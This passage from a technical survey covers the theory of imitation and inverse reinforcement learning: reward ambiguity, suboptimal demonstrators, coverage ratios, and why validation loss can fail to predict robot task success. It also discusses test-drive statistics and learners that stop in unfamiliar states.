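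Errors can also be large for actions that the driver rarely takes. If the driver swerves across the road once in a million opportunities, the inferred value of swerving is about 14λ points below that of driving on. If the driver swerves once in a billion, it is about 21λ points below. A few thousand recordings would almost certainly contain no swerves in either case. This error may do no harm, because the learner would avoid swerving under either reward, but it matters if the learner later has to weigh swerving against hitting something.

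### Demonstrators with known limits

Imperfect demonstrators can add information that an optimal one doesn't provide. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti et al., 2024) considers a learner that observes one optimal expert and several weaker ones, and knows the most that each weaker expert can lose relative to the optimal one. Suppose the optimal driver takes road 1, and a weaker driver, known to lose at most 0.1 points, takes road 2. Road 2 must then be worth between 0 and 0.1 points less than road 1. If each road can be worth anything from 0 to 1, observing the weaker driver reduces the set of possible rewards to 19% of its size with the optimal driver alone.

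The weaker driver provides no information if they take the same road as the optimal driver, or if the known limit is so loose that any behaviour satisfies it. In the car park, no driver can use exit B while it is locked, so observing any number of weaker drivers would not show what it is worth. Poiani and colleagues also find that estimating the smaller set is harder than estimating the set for a single expert, since the learner has to estimate the weaker experts' behaviour too.

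Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not assume that any demonstrator is optimal. Each demonstrator comes with a declared limit on how far its performance falls below the optimum, and the learner keeps the set of rewards that satisfy every limit. Adding a demonstrator therefore never enlarges this set.

They give a condition that guarantees the set will shrink. Suppose the existing demonstrators have covered 200 combinations of state and action, and a new one spends 10% of its time on other combinations. The set shrinks if the new demonstrator's limit is below 0.1/200, or 0.0005. On the scale Kim and colleagues use, all the rewards add up to 1, so with 3,000 combinations the average reward is about 0.0003. The guarantee therefore requires a new demonstrator that performs quite well and also visits new combinations.

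Shrinking the set of possible rewards is not enough to recover the right ones. One theorem bounds the remaining error by the difference between the best behaviour and some mixture of the demonstrators, plus that mixture's declared limit. If the mixture spends 5% of its time on the wrong combinations of situation and action, the difference is 0.10, and a limit of 0.01 brings the bound to 0.11. This bound excludes some rewards that concentrate on a few situations, but it guarantees nothing about a reward spread evenly over thousands of situations.

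Another theorem doesn't need any demonstrator to be close to optimal. Suppose a driver is perfect in town but loses 10 points on the motorway, and the declared limit on the driver's total loss is exactly 10. The learner can reject a reward that keeps the motorway loss at 10 and also makes the town driving suboptimal, because the total loss would exceed the limit. A reward under which the motorway matters less could stay within the limit, and the learner would then need another demonstrator to rule it out. The theorem requires enough demonstrators to rule out every seriously wrong reward in this way, with declared limits close to their actual losses.

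Kim and colleagues also construct cases where two common alternatives, maximum-entropy IRL and learning from rankings of the demonstrators, keep a fixed error even as the bound for their own method becomes arbitrarily small. These theorems assume that each demonstrator's behaviour is known exactly, so the sample size is the number of demonstrators rather than the number of recordings. They also assume that the declared limits are correct. A limit that is too small can exclude the true reward, and no choice of upper limits excludes a constant reward. Kim and colleagues therefore add rules for choosing a reward within the set.

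### Rewards that transfer to new conditions

An ambiguity that is harmless under the recorded conditions can cause large losses under others. Suppose that turning left at a junction leads to the bridge and turning right leads to a tunnel, and the learner has inferred the shaped reward that deducts 10 points for turning left and adds 10 for being on the bridge. If roadworks swap the two roads, a left turn loses 10 points with no bonus to offset them, and a right turn gains 10 with no deduction. If left is still better by 5 points under the true reward, the shaped reward favours right by 15.

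Demonstrations after the swap would expose the error, because the driver would still turn left. Earlier studies found that demonstrations under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can be enough to resolve this kind of ambiguity for a noisily rational expert. Raising the barrier at exit B would also show which exit the driver prefers.

Villin and colleagues study how to choose the conditions under which the expert demonstrates. This suits a robotics laboratory that can easily change an object's friction or weight but has limited operator time. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is noisily rational with a known temperature.

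Their algorithm first requests demonstrations under each available set of dynamics in turn. Once its estimate of the reward is reliable enough, it calculates which dynamics would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, and requests the next demonstrations under those dynamics. The calculation uses how much the expert's best policy responds to each change in the reward. If a change has no effect on the policy under certain dynamics, no number of demonstrations under those dynamics can reveal it. For example, changing the reward for exit B has no effect on the policy while the barrier is down.

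After the first phase, the worst loss over all the available dynamics shrinks as 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of rounds of demonstrations. This rate doesn't depend on how many sets of dynamics there are. The loss includes the bonus for random actions that defines a noisily rational expert, so the loss of reward alone may shrink more slowly. For dynamics outside the available collection, some error can remain no matter how many demonstrations are added.

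The guarantee for the first phase requires far more data than anyone could collect. The requirement grows with the fourth power of the horizon, so doubling the length of a run multiplies it by about 16. Even for runs of 10 steps, the formula requires about 260 million demonstrations under each set of dynamics, assuming features no larger than 1, a temperature of 1, an effective dimension of 10, δ = 0.05 and one unit of information about the least-known part of the reward from each pass through the dynamics. Villin and colleagues describe the bound as conservative, and a much shorter first phase was enough in their experiments. Their method learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with.

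They also extend the guarantees to experts who don't quite fit the model, for example because the assumed temperature is wrong. The additional loss is proportional to how far the expert falls short of the model's ideal behaviour. This is more encouraging than the results of Skalse and Abate, but it bounds lost performance instead of the error in the reward. It is also useful only if the expert's shortfall is small.

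Changing the dynamics can't correct for a mistake that the expert makes under all of them. If the driver wrongly believes that exit B leads to a dead end, raising the barrier will only produce more recordings of the driver leaving by A. A learner that assumes the driver is well informed will infer a low reward for B, however many car parks it observes.

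## How a learner can meet the bound and still fail outside the expert's states

Suppose the driver stays on the road in every recorded drive, and Π contains two policies that copy the driver exactly in every state the driver can reach. Off the road, one brakes and the other accelerates. Both have zero imitation error. No number of recordings can distinguish them, and every bound computed from the recordings is the same for both.

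This is harmless as long as the car stays on the road. But if a steering error, an unusual starting position or an icy surface puts it off the road, what it does next depends on the policy that training happened to select, which may depend on the network's random initial weights.

### True bounds and failing policies

A team may have bounded the error only on the driver's states. If both policies have a 0.1% chance of steering off the road at each step, neither returns once it does, because one stops on the verge and the other carries on into a field. As in the earlier example of permanent slips, each loses 4.9 points on average over 100 steps. A policy with the same imitation error that steers back within one step loses only 0.1 points on average.

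*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) points out that scoring a robot against a fixed human record assumes that the robot never leaves the states in the data. In its simple model of a robot that does leave them, each error raises the error rate by a fixed amount until the robot is wrong at every step. If the rate starts at 1% and each error adds 10 percentage points, the first error comes after 100 steps on average, and the rate reaches 100% about 27 steps later. A test on the human's record would show a 1% error rate throughout.

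A bound on total reward covers the learner's own driving, but only as an average over runs. Suppose a theorem guarantees that the learner departs from the driver in at most 1% of drives. In 10,000 drives, about 100 may contain a departure, and the theorem doesn't limit what the learner does afterwards. If a drive can lose at most R = 100 points, the average loss is still guaranteed to be at most one point per drive.

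That figure excludes any harm larger than R. Stopping on the verge and accelerating into a field lose the same number of points, because every step off the road earns zero. If every departure ends in a crash that does 10,000 points of damage, the damage averages 100 points per drive, as much as a perfect drive earns. A team can count the damage as negative reward, but this raises R from 100 to 10,100. The log-loss theorem would then require about 141,000 recordings, instead of 1,401, to guarantee a gap of at most 10 points.

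Conditions can also change between recording and use. Suppose 5% of the recorded drives start at night and the learner fails in 1% of drives overall. If all its failures happen at night, it fails in 20% of night drives. A taxi company that uses the car only at night makes night starts 20 times as common, so its cars fail in 20% of drives. More generally, if no starting state becomes more than 20 times as common, the failure rate can rise at most twentyfold. If the recordings include no night drives, this argument gives no bound on the company's failure rate.

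Changed dynamics can be worse, because the ratio of new to old probabilities multiplies at every step. If each possible next state becomes at most 5% more likely than before, a particular 100-step drive can become up to 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, times as likely. A 1% guarantee then becomes a bound of about 131%, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 100%.

Robot models that score well on a benchmark can fail when its conditions change. *Physical AI* describes LIBERO-Plus, which changes seven aspects of a set of simulated tasks. Changing the camera cut the success rate of one model, which had a single external view, from 95.3% to 16.8%. On LIBERO-PRO, which varies the objects, starting states, instructions and surroundings, models that had scored above 90% fell to zero. Some models carried out the same actions when their inputs changed, which suggests that they had memorised sequences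 of actions.

### What the log-loss theorem covers

The log-loss theorem gives behaviour cloning a guarantee even when the learner is in control, by bounding the reward the learner loses. The bound already allows for losing all of R in any drive that departs from the driver's, so it holds whether the learner brakes or accelerates.

This answers the worry about imitation error, but only for the same task, starting distribution and reward range, and only if realizability and the theorem's other premises hold. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the damage beyond R or the night taxi. Foster and colleagues expect the instabilities of offline learning to occur in practice, and they describe existing theoretical assumptions as often too coarse to explain these instabilities.

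### Coverage ratios and three regimes

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, study what happens when the learner can't represent the expert, but the expert has visited the states where the learner ends up. They use a coverage ratio, C, which is the largest value over all states of

(how often the learner is in the state) / (how often the expert is in the state).

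In the earlier example, the wheel is over the white line in 0.1% of the driver's steps and 5% of the learner's, so the ratio of the learner's share to the driver's is 50. If the driver never crosses the line, the ratio is infinite.

A small C means that an error rate measured on the expert's states still carries some weight on the learner's. Suppose the learner disagrees with the driver in a fraction ε of the driver's steps. Even if the learner meets the difficult states C times as often, it disagrees in at most a fraction Cε of its own steps. Each wrong action costs at most μ if the driver could take over afterwards, so the performance gap is at most

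min(HCμε, H²ε),

where the second term is the classical bound for dense reward. With H = 100, C = 50, μ = 1 and ε = 0.1%, the first term is 5 points and the second is 10. If the drive becomes ten times as long and C stays the same, they rise to 50 and 1,000.

Spencer and colleagues use this to divide imitation problems into three regimes. They assume unlimited recordings, so any remaining error comes from the limits of the learner.

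| Regime | Is the expert in Π? | Coverage ratio | Loss for behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | No limit needed | Can fall to zero |
| Goldilocks | No | At most C | At most min(HCμε, H²ε) |
| Hard | No | Infinite | Up to order H²ε |

The paper concludes that, in the hard regime, the quadratic loss is unavoidable in the worst case unless the learner can ask the expert for help, as DAgger does.

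In the Goldilocks regime, a simulator can replace the expert's help. Spencer and colleagues propose a family of methods called ALICE. One of them runs the learner in the simulator to estimate how often it reaches each state, then weights each recorded step by the ratio of the learner's frequency in that state to the expert's. In 100,000 recorded steps, about 100 would show the driver with a wheel over the line. Each of them would count 50 times, so together they would make up 5% of the total weight. This makes training focus more on the states where the learner needs to be right.

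The weights depend on the learner's driving, which changes with training, so the method either trains a separate policy for each step in order or repeats the weighting and training until the process converges. If the weighted error is ε and the ratios are off by γ on average, the gap is at most Hμ(ε + γ), without the factor C. But reweighting can't supply an action for a state the driver never entered.

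Spencer and colleagues speculated that many practical problems belong in the Goldilocks regime, but the standard benchmarks of the time did not. Given 25 recordings per task, plain behaviour cloning came close to the expert on nearly all of seven simulated control tasks, which suggested that those tasks were too easy to reveal compounding error.

This case is "easy" only when data are plentiful, because the quadratic lower bound for lookup tables also holds when the learner can represent the expert. Even with plenty of data, training can cause problems.

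### Validation loss and task success

Most teams judge a cloned policy by its validation loss, its error on recordings kept out of training. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) tested this measure under conditions that should have been favourable. They had 1,000 recordings of 1,000 steps each from a deterministic simulated walker, and a learner that could represent the expert. The validation loss fell smoothly during training, but the learner's reward swung wildly, sometimes from one network update to the next.

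The swings persisted even when every update used new recordings. Smaller updates and larger batches of data reduced them but required much more computation. Averaging the network's weights over recent updates worked well and added almost no computation. Block and colleagues concluded that each update contained random variation too small to affect the validation loss, and that this variation grew as the walker's movements changed the states it met next.

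Studies from 2026 find that validation error is useful for some comparisons and misleading for others. In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared 27 robot policies in simulation. They calculated the rank correlation between error and success, which is −1 if lower error always goes with higher success and +1 if it always goes with lower success. They also tried a modified error that counts only decisive moments, such as grasping or inserting an object, and allows for small differences in timing.

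| Policies compared | Ordinary error | Error at decisive moments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 | −0.61 | −0.87 |
| One policy at five stages of training | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Policies trained on five amounts of data | +0.90 | −0.70 |
| Tested on tasks absent from training | −0.36 | −0.69 |

The ordinary error tracked progress perfectly within one training run but ranked the five dataset sizes almost in reverse order. Among all 27 policies, the one with the lowest ordinary error had a success rate 42.5 percentage points below that of the best policy. The best policy had the lowest modified error.

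Huang and colleagues warn that their measure still doesn't capture how actions change the world, so it may penalise a good solution that no demonstrator used. On physical robots, the correlations were also weaker when different people recorded the training and validation demonstrations. *WorldToken* (2026) also found mixed results. Across 50 policies, lower validation error generally went with higher success, but giving the policy ten past steps instead of five reduced both the error and the success rate.

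Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, ran 930 tests on a physical robot arm that had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. The study used four kinds of policy, trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations, and measured their errors on 25 other demonstrations. Within each kind, lower error went with higher success, but the number of training demonstrations predicted success just as well. Among policies of the same kind trained on the same demonstrations, error didn't predict which would succeed more often.

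Ranking different kinds of policy by error gave almost the reverse of their order by success rate. The variant with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 tests. The way error was measured may explain part of this reversal, because Cowling scored some policies on actions further in the future than others, and those are harder to predict.

The main reason for failure was that the arm never moved, which happened in 96% of tests of the variant with the lowest error. The demonstrations couldn't reveal this problem, because the demonstrator always moved eventually. Many demonstrations began with a short pause, when staying still was correct, so a policy that never moved scored well on those steps. Removing the pauses from the training data raised success from 2 in 40 tests to 34 in 70, although the validation error, measured on different frames, looked slightly worse.

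The same study includes a close physical equivalent of the two policies that differ only off the road. Cowling trained four copies of the SmolVLA model on the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds. Their validation errors differed by about 1%, but they started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 out of 10 tests. Among all the tests in which SmolVLA started moving, validation error predicted success well, with a rank correlation of −0.81.

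Lighting also contributed to the failures, because the tests took place in dimmer light than the demonstrations. When Cowling used brighter light, the variant that had rarely moved started in 16 of 50 tests, compared with 2 of 50 for the same trained networks in dim light.

The choice of error measure also matters. Some robot policies learn to remove noise added to recorded actions, and their validation loss measures how well they do this. In Cowling's experiments, this loss rose to between two and five times its initial value during training, while the error in the policies' actions stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Stopping when the loss was lowest would have ended training after a tenth of its planned length.

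These results come from one task on one robot arm, with about ten tests per trained policy, so the exact correlations may not apply elsewhere. But they show that low validation error doesn't guarantee success, even under conditions close to those of the recordings.

### Test runs by the learner

Letting the learner drive provides more direct evidence. The team now counts failures instead of disagreements with the driver, but the arithmetic is the same as in the earlier check with 299 held-out drives. If the team sees no failures in 300 independent drives, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

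| Test drives without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

Unlike a comparison with held-out recordings, this test doesn't penalise harmless differences from the driver. It also includes mistakes that result from the learner's own earlier actions. But it covers only failures that the team would notice, under the conditions of the test. Three hundred drives on a dry road don't show whether the learner can drive safely in snow. As with recordings, many drives on the same street provide less evidence than the same number on different streets.

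Choosing among several policies weakens the result. Suppose a team tests 20 policies, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and keeps any that completes 299 drives without a failure. There is a 64% chance that at least one passes. To keep that chance below 5%, the team must require 597 drives without a failure from each policy.

If the car never leaves the road during testing, the team doesn't know whether it would brake or accelerate off the road. It can find out by starting some drives on the verge, in a simulator or with a safety driver. Suppose the car stays on the road in 299 ordinary drives and recovers in all of 29 drives that start on the verge. Then, with 95% confidence in each case, it leaves the road in fewer than 1% of drives and fails to recover in fewer than 10% of cases. Together, these results put the failure rate below 0.1% with at least 90% confidence. Reaching the same assurance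 with ordinary drives alone would take 2,302 drives without a failure. This method works only if the car can't fail in any other way and the 29 starting positions are representative of the ones it would reach by itself.

Cowling proposes a similar targeted check for the failure in which the arm never moves. A researcher would show the policy the opening images of a demonstration and see whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second. The check wouldn't require the robot, but nobody yet knows how well it would predict whether the real arm starts moving.

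### Measuring coverage

Test drives also let a team compare the learner's states with the recorded ones. If the learner often has a wheel over the line and the driver rarely does, the team can estimate the ratio of the learner's frequency to the driver's and record more examples of that state. If the recordings contain no such examples, the team can't put an upper limit on the ratio.

The estimate depends on which features of a state the team compares. Cowling used the camera images to measure how far each ball was from the nearest ball in the training demonstrations. For the held-out demonstrations, the median distance fell from 19 millimetres with 12 training demonstrations to 5 millimetres with 200. The two test positions with the lowest success rates, 22% and 25%, were the furthest from any ball in the smallest training set. The position with the highest success rate, 45%, was much closer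 to a ball in that set.

The pattern could be a coincidence, since there were only ten test positions, and it disappeared when the policies had 200 demonstrations. Good coverage of ball positions also didn't compensate for dim light or get a motionless arm to start moving. Measuring coverage can reveal a gap in the recordings but can't rule out others.

### Learning when to stop

A learner can also avoid unfamiliar situations by stopping or handing control back to the driver. Goel and colleagues prove a guarantee for such a learner when the dynamics change in any way at all. It has ordinary recordings from the old conditions. It also has recordings of the same driver in the new conditions that show the states but not the actions, such as dashcam videos that don't record the steering. For deterministic policies, the algorithm has three steps:

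1. Keep every policy in Π that fits all the old recordings, and choose one of them to drive.
2. Use the recordings from the new conditions to select a small group of the other remaining policies, called validators.
3. Drive for as long as every validator agrees with the chosen policy, and stop at the first disagreement.

If the chosen policy would brake on the verge but one validator would accelerate, the car stops there without any check of which action is right.

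If the driver's own policy belongs to Π, it is among the policies that fit the old recordings. Using all of those policies as validators would therefore make the car always stop before it first departed from the driver's policy. But the car might also stop constantly on familiar roads, since each extra validator is another policy that could disagree.

A small group of validators is enough because of a symmetry. Suppose the algorithm draws 19 validators and one more policy at random from the same distribution. All 20 are equally likely to be the first to disagree with the chosen policy, so the extra policy disagrees before all the validators at most one time in 20. Goel and colleagues use game theory to extend this to any particular remaining policy, including the driver's, by choosing the validators at random in a suitable way.

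The recordings from the new conditions show which states the validators need to watch. Until the learner first departs from what the driver would do, it drives just as the driver would, so its first mistake must come in a state that the driver also reaches under the new conditions. The algorithm needs only a record of these states, without the driver's actions in them.

The guarantee limits how often the car stops under the old conditions and how much it loses before stopping under the new ones. For deterministic policies with shared parameters, reducing both the stopping rate and the loss as a share of the largest possible total to ε takes on the order of log|Π|/ε² recordings of each kind, ignoring other logarithmic factors. With a million policies and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 155,000 recordings of each kind to guarantee that the car stops in at most 5% of drives under the old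 conditions and loses at most 17.5 points out of 100 before stopping under the new ones. This is over a hundred times the 1,401 recordings needed for a 10-point guarantee when conditions stay the same.

A car that stops at the first sign of snow on every drive can satisfy this guarantee, because stopping under the new conditions carries no penalty. Goel and colleagues can limit the stopping rate under those conditions only if the change in conditions is also limited. They also analyse a version in which the driver takes over when the learner stops, and measure the loss over the whole drive. Including the loss after the handover matters on a motorway, where a car might drive acceptably until it stops but leave the driver in a position from which nobody could recover.

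The results are weaker when the driver varies their actions. In the worst case, even a single decision then requires on the order of log|Π|/ε³ labelled recordings, and Goel and colleagues don't have an efficient algorithm for selecting the validators. If Π doesn't contain the driver, the guarantee also weakens as the best policy in Π becomes more likely to depart from the driver at some point in a drive. A learner can stop in many situations where its recordings are uninformative, but the guarantee still requires enough data and a policy class that nearly contains the driver.
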